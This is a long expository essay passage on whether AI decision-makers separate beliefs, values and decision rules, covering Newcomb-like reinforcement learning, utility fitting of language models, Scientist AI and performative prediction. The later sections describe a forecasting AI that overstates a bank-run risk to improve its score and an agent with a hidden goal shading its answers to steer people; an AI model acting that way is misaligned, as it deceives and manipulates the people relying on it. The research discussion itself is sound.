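A value-equivalent model can leave out information that another decision rule needs. Suppose a robot can take a risky corridor, which leads with equal chances to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, or a safe corridor, which leads to a state worth 4. The model could replace the risky corridor's two outcomes with a single state worth 5. A planner that maximises expected value takes the risky corridor with either this model or the true one. A maximin planner should take the safe corridor, because its worst outcome is 4 and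 the risky corridor's is 0. With the simplified model, it would compare 4 with 5 and take the risky corridor.

### Cautious users

Omnipredictors can serve some users who don't simply minimise expected loss. Consider a user who wants to minimise conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share α of cases. This average is the lowest value, over all numbers z, of

z + (1/α) × expected value of max(loss − z, 0)

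For any fixed threshold z, max(loss − z, 0) is convex if the original loss is. An omnipredictor with error δ for convex losses can therefore match any rival's average loss over the worst fraction α of cases to within δ/α. If δ is 0.01 and the user cares about the worst tenth of cases, that gap is at most 0.1. This guarantee is ten times weaker than the original, but the predictor needs no retraining. However, the right z depends on the whole population of cases, so the user has to know how often the predictor gives each forecast as well as its forecast for the current case.

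Users of maxmin expected utility are harder to serve because they need a range of probabilities, which post-processing cannot recover from a single forecast.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) tests what happens when the decision rule changes after training. It compares two predictors on made-up transport problems, using both with a robust rule that guards against errors in the predicted costs. One was trained with SPO+ for the ordinary rule, and the other with a version of SPO+ that includes the robust rule. The second led to equal or lower costs throughout, although its predictions were less accurate. The two were about equal when the problem was small or the linear model was correct, and the second did better when there were more decisions to make or the true costs were nonlinear. A predictor trained for one rule can therefore still be usable under another, but how much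 this raises costs depends on how good the model is.

In sense 3, the probability model separates well from the users' exact values and less well from their decision rule. Waiting to learn the loss function requires almost no extra data if the builder knows roughly what kinds of loss to expect. A builder who doesn't know the decision rule has to decide whether the model should output a mean, a full distribution or a range of distributions, and post-processing can't restore information the model leaves out.

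## Whether trained AI systems contain separate beliefs, values and a rule

Heckerman built the part of Pathfinder that held its probabilities separately, so he could point to it. The developers of most current AI systems can't do this, because training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers together until its outputs score well, and nobody labels any of them as a belief, a value or a rule. The trained system may still choose as if it followed a particular decision rule. If so, the rule came from the training method and the scoring, whether or not the developers thought about it.

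### How training can settle the decision theory

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The environment responds both to the action an agent takes and to its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. Self-driving cars are a realistic example. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and careful driving looks worthwhile. Once people know that all cars of that type are careful, they may start cutting in front of them, which makes the cars' trips longer.

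In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the open box contains 5. The predictor fills the closed box with probability p, which is the agent's own probability of taking only that box. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5

Taking both boxes yields 5 more whatever p is, so the agent learns to do it more often. But then p falls, and the predictor fills the box less often. The agent's average reward is

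p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The agent could get 10 by always taking one box, but it learns its way down to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it is best assuming the agent follows it, and some versions of causal decision theory require this. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city with probability one half. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from rare experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it never settles on a policy.

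Other agents do better. In one variant, an agent caught by Death in Aleppo still earns a reward of 5, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Simulated agents whose probability of choosing an action rose smoothly with its estimated value reliably found this policy if they became less random slowly enough.

This kind of training does not always produce causal decision theorists. An agent that stops experimenting early may keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both pays more. And if the predictor predicts each individual action with fixed accuracy, the opaque box is usually full when the agent takes only that box, and the agent's average payoff will be higher for taking one box. The same learning algorithm therefore leads to opposite choices in two versions of Newcomb's problem, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone which decision theory an agent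 will end up with.

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, to future work. A similar pressure can arise with these methods. Suppose many copies of a model play a prisoner's dilemma against one another, and training reinforces answers that score above the group's average. Each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a share c of the copies cooperates, cooperators average 3c and defectors average 3c + 1. Training therefore favours defection whatever the value of c, and the copies end up with 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if they all cooperated.

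### When an overseer scores the agent

Developers often train a system on the scores that an overseer, either a person or another program, gives its actions. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that this involves two decision theories. The agent uses one to work out which action will score highest, and the overseer may use another to decide what score an action deserves.

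Whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory determines the choice depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, and one box holds $1,000 while the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. If the overseer sees how much money the agent ended up with, she can score the agent by that amount and doesn't need to know which boxes it took. The agent then faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem, so a causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whichever theory the overseer holds.

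Now suppose that someone secretly invests the winnings in the overseer's goals, so that she sees only which boxes the agent took. She has to estimate the result:

| Overseer | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | **900,000** | 101,000 |
| Causal, with a 50% chance that the box is full | 500,000 | **501,000** |

The agent's action directly causes its score, so causal and evidential agents agree about which action will score higher. The overseer's decision theory therefore determines what the agent does. An engineer could replace the agent's causal reasoning with evidential reasoning without changing its behaviour.

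Once the agent has acted, a causal overseer agrees that someone who took one box probably has more money, so the evidential scores are the more accurate estimates. But if she gives those scores, she will train the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. She has to either give scores she thinks are inaccurate or accept an agent that chooses wrongly by her standards.

Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and whose overseer knows everything it knows. It covers only the two extreme cases, in which the overseer uses just the action or just its results, while real overseers may use both. Still, it gives a clear example of a system whose effective decision rule lies outside the part that makes the decision.

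### Newcomb-like questions for language models

These results don't show which decision theory any particular language model follows. One way to investigate this is to question the model directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. The set has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions about what the model itself recommends.

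*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds and uses the questions to measure how similarly two models reason. One attitude question is whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A mask could help if she is an evidential agent. If she can see the money, her choice gives her no new evidence about it, so she takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves one of them empty.

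Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. A model with this score can work out what various decision theories recommend. The score doesn't show which theory the model uses, because a model, like a philosophy student, can explain a theory without accepting it. The index leaves out the attitude questions because they have no correct answers. Even those questions record only what a model recommends in a described case, which may differ from what it does when it meets a copy of itself in actual use.

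### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure the values of language models. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 written outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked the models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

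They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest. To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They compared the utility inferred from a model's choices about each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models.

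This is a fairer test than Ramsey's method would allow, because the utilities of the prizes don't depend on assuming that the model maximises expected utility, though they do depend on the assumed form of the randomness. The test also doesn't show whether another rule, such as Buchak's, would fit the choices better.

Studies of newer models agree about some kinds of consistency and disagree about others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case. Yet its title describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had also found a gap. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest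 models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, roughly the requirement that adding an option shouldn't change how the others compare. Minimax regret also violates this requirement, so a utility for each outcome may not be enough to describe how these models choose when given more options. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites other tests that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

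Putting outcomes in a consistent order is also easier than assigning them consistent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models' numerical judgments of a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. The numbers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise. These judgments were about someone else's preferences, so they don't contradict the studies of models' own choices. The inconsistency matters for software that uses a model to estimate how much a user would pay for something and then maximises the result.

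If a model's choices fit expected utility well, that justifies using the fitted utilities to predict similar choices. It doesn't show that the network contains a list of utilities and a separate procedure for averaging them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to language models as it does to people, so other combinations of rewards and planners would produce the same choices. A perfect fit also wouldn't mean that the model chooses well. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

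Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is better evidence for an internal value model than choices alone, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the choices change as predicted.

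### Wording, order and forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether these preferences depend on how the question is put. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated programming work. The utilities stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence against the claim that the results come from one particular prompt. The tests do less to address the worry about open questions, because the model still had to pick one of two options in every version.

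The order of the options is a more serious problem. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, made the utilities better at predicting other choices. That supports their interpretation, since averaging would be unlikely to help if the order were hiding strong preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that order still matters in newer models. All but one of the open-weight models in the study favoured the first option to some degree, and the analysis had to correct for this.

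Forcing a choice also makes the completeness axiom hard to test. The axiom requires that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it can't compare them. Mazeika and colleagues instead measured decisiveness, which can't distinguish indifference from being unable to compare the outcomes.

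The fitted utilities can also conflict with a model's direct answers. Those for GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in some countries several times as much as lives in others, but the model might deny this preference if asked directly. An observer would need a reason to count the forced choices, rather than the denial, as evidence of its values.

### Stated probabilities, bets and decisions

Beliefs are easier to check than values, because an experimenter can ask for a probability and then offer a decision that depends on it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked the models whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher result. They used 500 cases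 of each kind and collected 16 separate answers for each case, including probabilities, bets and decisions.

They assumed that a single hidden number, the degree of belief, accounted for all 16 answers. Such a number could reproduce any behaviour if its connection to the answers were complicated enough, so they required the connection to be simple. A higher degree of belief must go with a higher stated probability and a greater chance that the model acts as though the event will happen.

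For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions, and beliefs inferred from the decisions predicted the stated probabilities. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse.

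Smolin and Wilder also varied the decision while keeping the case the same. They posed equivalent problems in three ways:

- Act if the probability is above 1/3.
- Missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm.
- A bet gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise.

An expected utility maximiser acts above a probability of 1/3 in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this threshold, and to the lower thresholds in other versions. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities. Smolin and Wilder note that caution could explain this. For example, under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the bet is worth 3p² − 1, so the agent should accept only if p is above about 58%.

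This experiment is the best evidence so far that a language model can have something like separable beliefs. One number predicts the model's answers even when the instructions change how it should use that number, which is close to sense 1 of separability. But with two states and two options, many rules amount to acting when the number is above some threshold, so the experiment can't show that the model would otherwise maximise expected utility. It also doesn't locate the belief inside the network.

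It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. When Smolin and Wilder let two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times before stating a probability, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. Two runs of the same model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence.

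Beliefs that predict a model's decisions about each event separately may still be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a share price will rise by more than 5%, but only a 45% chance that it will rise at all. Someone could sell the model a $1 bet on the larger rise for 50 cents, buy a $1 bet on any rise from it for 45 cents, and make at least 5 cents whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from models' forecasts of stock returns. It found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had more logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the incoherence ten times worse.

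ACCoRD, another test in the index by Cooper and colleagues, examines stated beliefs and preferences about conceptual questions. For example, it checks that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A. The best models remain well below a perfect score, although the decision theory questions are nearly solved. Models are evidently better at reasoning about decision rules than at supplying the consistent beliefs and preferences those rules need.

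### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

A model may also fail to carry out a rule that it has understood. In the variant of Death in Damascus that Bell and colleagues tested, the best policy requires going to Aleppo two thirds of the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether models can randomize in this way by telling six of them the exact probabilities with which to choose between two actions. When the probabilities were unequal, the three frontier models chose the likelier action almost every time, and reasoning made choices more predictable. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six chose each action about half the time, but they switched actions in 80–99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about 50% for a fair coin.

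When the frontier models could use a random number generator, they chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions, where exact mixing would average 166. An observer who had seen only their earlier choices, made without the generator, might have inferred unusual values or a different decision rule. The experimenter had given the models the right rule, and they had lacked only a way to randomise.

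Models' descriptions of how they choose may also be inaccurate. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a language model's stated probabilities of choosing each option differ from the probabilities implied by its actual choices. Asking a model to describe its decision rule is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it chooses.

### Changing one part and keeping the others

If a trained model has separate beliefs, values and a decision rule, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's values. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as the assembly did. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The rate at which it named its highest-utility option on open-ended questions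 fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

They conclude that the model mostly kept its way of using utilities. The results fit that conclusion, but the connection between the model's expressed preferences and its open answers was weak to begin with, at 36.6%, and the training could change weights throughout the network. The experiment shows that training can change a model's expressed preferences without greatly weakening that connection, but it doesn't show that the training replaced a distinct value model.

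Researchers have also tried to change models' attitudes to risk directly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) first estimated a model's risk preferences from a long series of choices. It then found a matching pattern in the network's internal activity and used this pattern to construct a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the activity to shift behaviour in a chosen direction. The study applied such vectors to risky choices, judgments of how risky things are and writing about risk. The changes carried over to tasks quite unlike the original choices.

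That range makes the method more useful but also makes it harder to tell what has changed. A model that comes to judge an activity as riskier may have become more cautious, or it may now think harm is more likely. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 50% and accepts a bet that gains 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. After steering, it refuses the bet. If its probability is still 50%, its beliefs haven't changed, so its values or its rule must have. If its probability has fallen to 30%, an expected utility maximiser with the same values would refuse too. Asking the model for probabilities before and after steering, with the kind of questions that Smolin and Wilder use, would distinguish these cases.

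## What this means for designing artificial decision-makers

Researchers who steer a trained network have to work out afterwards whether they changed its probability model, its value model or its decision rule. Engineers building a new system can avoid this by writing the three as separate programs. They then have to decide what the programs pass to one another, which depends on the decision rule.

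### What each rule needs from the models

| Rule | Beliefs | Values | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One distribution | Sizes of differences | Nothing |
| Maximin | A list of each act's possible outcomes | Order only | Nothing |
| Minimax regret | A list of possible states | Sizes of differences | The full menu of acts |
| Maxmin expected utility | A set of distributions | Sizes of differences | Nothing |
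| Risk-weighted expected utility | One full distribution | Sizes of differences | A risk function |
| Average of the worst cases | One full distribution | Sizes of differences | The fraction that counts as worst |
| Causal expected utility | One distribution and a causal graph | Sizes of differences | Nothing |
| Functional decision theory | One distribution, and what depends on the agent's decision function | Sizes of differences | Nothing |

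Swapping one decision rule for another can break the connection between the rule and the probability and value models. In one obvious case, an engineer who wants to switch to minimax regret has to rewrite a program that scores one act at a time, because the regret of an act depends on the other available acts.

Changing the decision rule can also cause failures that produce no error message. Suppose a delivery robot's neural network gives every outcome at least a tiny probability, as such networks usually do. Under expected utility, a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision hardly matters. If the engineer switches to maximin and treats every outcome with a positive probability as possible, all routes have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally.

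The engineer could tell the robot to ignore states with a probability below 0.1%. The robot would then consider a state with a probability of 0.15%, but ignore it if the model split it into two states of 0.075% each. Its choices would therefore depend on how finely the model divides up the world, which makes no difference under expected utility.

### Modular models and a decision that isn't modular

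Engineers also want to divide each model into smaller pieces. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, discuss a military transport planner that has to consider cost, lateness, safety and the type of cargo. Specifying a utility for every combination is impractical, so they want to specify utilities for each feature separately and combine them as needed. This makes sense only if preferences between gambles on one feature don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. How much work this saves depends on how far the independence extends. With ten features, the weaker of their two standard forms of independence requires on the order of 1,000 scaling constants, and the stronger one requires about ten.

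Dividing both models neatly is still not enough to divide the decision. La Mura and Shoham (1999), in *Expected Utility Networks*, draw a diagram with two kinds of link between variables, one for dependence in probability and one for dependence in utility. Two variables are independent in utility if changing one multiplies utility by the same factor whatever the value of the other. For example, suppose being ill and poor is worth 1, wealth alone 2, health alone 3, and both together 6. Wealth doubles utility in sickness and in health, so the two are independent. If both together were worth 4, they would not be. (These factors depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which expected utility leaves open, so an engineer has to settle that first.)

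Now suppose an ambulance can take a toll road or the main road, and nobody cares which road it takes. A patient it reaches in time has a utility of 3 and one it reaches late has a utility of 1. The road and the arrival are independent in utility, because changing the road multiplies utility by 1 in either case. But the ambulance arrives in time with probability 0.9 by the toll road and 0.6 by the main road:

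toll road: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

main road: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

The choice of road matters because it affects the arrival. A sub-program that chose roads using only the utility of the roads themselves would have no basis for picking the toll road.

La Mura and Shoham prove that if two groups of variables are independent in both probability and utility, they are also independent in expected utility. Two simpler agents can then make the two sets of decisions without sharing information and do as well as one agent that makes them all. This result is about expected utility, and under a cautious rule such as r(p) = p², even an unrelated coin toss can reverse a preference. An engineer who changes the rule may therefore need one program to make decisions that two used to make separately.

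### Three ways to build the system

| Design | What engineers can inspect | What they can replace | What they can test alone | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, objective and rule | All three parts | Any part, if the new one fits the connections | Forecasts against records, and the rule on invented problems | Some accuracy where the decision needs it most |
| One system trained end to end | Behaviour, and whatever probes can find | Little without retraining | Only the whole | Reuse, and a clear account of why it chose |
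| Shared predictor with the rule added afterwards | Forecasts and the rule | The losses, and sometimes the rule | The predictor's calibration | Anything the forecasts leave out |

The main advantage of keeping the parts separate, as Pathfinder does, is that people can find out which part is wrong. If the program gives bad advice, a doctor can compare its probabilities with patients' records and check its utilities by asking patients. Testing each part separately doesn't guarantee that the parts will work well together, though, because an agent with a sound forecast and a coherent rule can still abandon its own plans.

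End-to-end, decision-focused training makes the most sense when the available model can't describe everything and the decision will stay the same. If the decision changes, any errors the training left in the model could affect the new one.

A shared predictor, such as an omnipredictor, is a good compromise when many users have different values, but it works less well when they use different decision rules. If a system's owner expects to change the rule, predicting full distributions, or ranges of distributions, from the start is probably worth the extra resources.

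### Earlier blueprints

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed four components that the builders of a superintelligent machine would have to choose. Goal content is what the machine should pursue. Its decision theory could be causal, evidential or some other kind. Epistemology includes the machine's initial probabilities and how it reasons about who it is and when it exists. Ratification concerns whether people should review the machine's plans before it carries them out. Bostrom also considered an indirect approach, in which the machine would use whatever decision theory its builders would have chosen after long thought. The researcher Paul Christiano argued that builders needn't settle decision theory before creating human-level AI.

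The list is a useful checklist, but builders can't safely choose each item without considering the others. For example, a machine with causal decision theory and a halfer's beliefs would be open to a Dutch book in situations like Sleeping Beauty's.

"Guaranteed Safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that must prove that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proposal separates the standards for judging a decision from the process that produces it. The AI system could therefore be a single network trained end to end, and nobody would need to find a decision rule inside it. However, the proof is only as reliable as the world model, and a model detailed enough to cover a machine's effects on society would be very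 hard to build.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a system that would predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) named it Scientist AI and suggested using it for scientific research, as a safeguard on other AI systems, and to help build more capable AI safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the original plan, in which engineers would train a world model and an inference machine from scratch.

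By 2026 the plan had become more specific. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a Predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a web page says the Earth is flat, the data record only that someone wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments. The generator needn't be neutral, because the Predictor, which they call the estimator, checks its output.

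The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them.

A separate program called the scaffold makes the decisions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering will cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

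The rule for withholding answers compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without the answer. If the difference is above a threshold, the system gives no prediction. This choice of scale matters:

| Chance of harm without the answer | With the answer | Increase in log-odds | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | 29 percentage points |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 4.61 | 0.099 percentage points |

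A strict threshold blocks both answers, but a threshold of 4 would block the second and release the first. An owner who cares about the expected number of disasters would rather block the first and release the second. That owner could switch to a limit on the increase in probability without retraining the Predictor, because both rules use the same two forecasts.

Other changes to the decision rule would be harder. Weighing the benefits of an answer against the harm requires a value model, which this safeguard doesn't have. Maxmin expected utility requires a range of probabilities, but the Predictor gives only one for each question. Maximin would need a probability cut-off, because the trained Predictor's outputs are always above 0 and below 1.

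Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even with the safeguard. They prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, since causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training never rewards. But they haven't measured either number, and they give requirements for preparing the data but not a complete method. The theorem is therefore a reason to test the design, but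 it isn't yet strong evidence that a real Predictor would be safe.

Critics object that anyone who acts on a predictor's answers has built an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. The separation can still be valuable. If an agent with a hidden goal learned that people would respond differently to its answer, it might change the answer to get the same result, whereas an honest predictor would change its answer only if the different response changed how likely the predicted event was.

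### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts affect the events they predict. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, scoring a predictor on accuracy gives it a similar incentive to make the world more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the AI announces probability p, the actual probability is

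f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Publishing a forecast of 30% would make the actual probability 24.6%, but a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right.

Suppose the AI wants to maximise the quadratic score, a standard measure that rewards honest forecasts of events the forecaster can't affect:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happens) − p² − (1 − p)²

Announcing 10% has an expected score of 0.82. Announcing 100% raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892, the highest available. The AI would therefore overstate the danger and nearly guarantee a run, although it could have published an accurate forecast of 10%.

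Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate. For events with two outcomes, they can design scores that make the error as small as they like if the forecast's influence is limited. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Some training methods, such as repeatedly refitting a model to the data that its last version produced, lead to accurate forecasts. But if forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, accuracy doesn't determine which one to announce.

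In reply, Bengio and colleagues propose training the Predictor on fixed data and using it to predict what would happen if the system announced a given number. It would predict 24.6% for an announcement of 30%, and 10% for an announcement of 10%. The scaffold can then find the forecasts that would be accurate if announced and choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, including safety. If no forecast would be accurate, it can publish the closest one.

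Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could instead choose a forecast without considering the consequences, for example by favouring the most uncertain one. In the bank's case this would be 60%, the closest to even odds. This neutral rule would make a run six times as likely as it needs to be. Withholding the forecast is also an act that depositors might react to.

The objection is correct that publishing a forecast can require a decision based on values, but this doesn't show that the same program has to make both the forecast and the decision. A more serious difficulty is that the Predictor's answers about hypothetical announcements may be inaccurate, since most of those announcements never happen. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

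The questions about announcements also contain part of a decision theory. Bengio and colleagues require causal supposition, meaning that supposing an announcement can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. An owner who wanted the scaffold to reason evidentially would have to ask the Predictor a different kind of question.

### Whose attitude to risk

Even if a machine's attitude to risk is a separate setting, someone has to choose it. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether a machine such as a self-driving car acts as a proxy for a "low-level" agent, such as its owner, or a "high-level" one, such as a designer or regulator who controls many machines. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

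Engineers usually program machines to maximise the expected achievement of their goals, which makes the machines risk-neutral. Thoma points out that people are often cautious in the same situations, and that this caution does not always seem irrational or immoral. A machine that acts on its owner's behalf should therefore be able to act as cautiously as its owner would. But a regulator should consider the combined effect of all the machines, and Thoma argues that from this perspective each machine should be risk-neutral.

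For example, suppose a shortcut saves a delivery van 2.5 minutes half the time and costs it 1 minute otherwise. A cautious owner with r(p) = p² scores it as

−1 + 0.25 × 3.5 = −0.125

and refuses. A company with the same risk function and 1,000 vans that face independent gambles of this kind expects to save 750 minutes in total, and even its cautious score is about 719. It wants every van to take the shortcut.

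This argument depends on the gambles being largely independent. If all 1,000 vans use the same faulty map, they may all gain or lose together. In that case the company's score is −125, and it should refuse for the same reason as the single owner. Machines that share software can easily make the same mistakes, so evaluating their gambles together doesn't always justify risk neutrality.

Thoma considers two arguments for taking the owner's perspective. If only owners can be held responsible for what their machines do, it seems unfair to blame them for choices that make sense only from the designer's perspective. And where reasonable people disagree, letting each owner choose is one way for companies and governments to stay neutral. But personal settings can create collective problems. For example, each car owner might choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer everyone to choose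 a considerate one.

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* contrasts treating an AI agent as its user's proxy with treating it as an off-the-shelf tool, and adds that developers have moral duties of their own. *Taking risks on behalf of another* raises the broader question of whether we should defer to the risk attitudes of the people we choose for. If we should, developers need a decision rule that each user can adjust and a probability model that works with every setting. If a regulator sets one risk attitude for everyone, developers can build that attitude into the system.

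### Changing the rule in a dispatch system

Suppose a city's ambulance service uses a program to decide where to keep its spare ambulance overnight. The program minimises the average time it takes to reach a patient. After a bad flood, the director asks for one that plans for the worst case.

| Base | Ordinary night (0.90) | Ring-road crash (0.09) | Flood (0.01) | Average | Longest | Average of worst tenth |
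|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 6 | 20 | 60 | **7.8** | 60 | 24 |
| Ring road | 9 | 10 | 60 | 9.6 | 60 | **15** |
| Hill | 12 | 14 | 30 | 12.4 | **30** | 15.6 |

The director first has to define "worst case". Minimising the longest delay puts the ambulance on the hill, while minimising the average delay in the worst tenth of cases puts it on the ring road. The director could also use maxmin expected utility, which needs a range of probabilities. With the flood probability fixed at 1%, this rule selects the ring road if the chance of a crash could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, but the city centre if that chance can't exceed 20%.

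The engineers also have to reassess values by asking directly how bad a delay in a flood is compared with the same delay on an ordinary night. Suppose they originally inferred how bad delays are from dispatchers' choices, assuming that dispatchers maximise expected utility and that a minute's delay is equally bad every night. The same choices would fit dispatchers who think floods have a probability of 5% but that each minute of delay in a flood is only a fifth as bad, perhaps because fire crews reach patients by boat (with a small adjustment to how bad delays are on ordinary nights). The old program would make the same choices with either description, but a program that minimises the worst-case loss would choose the hill with the first and the ring road with the second.

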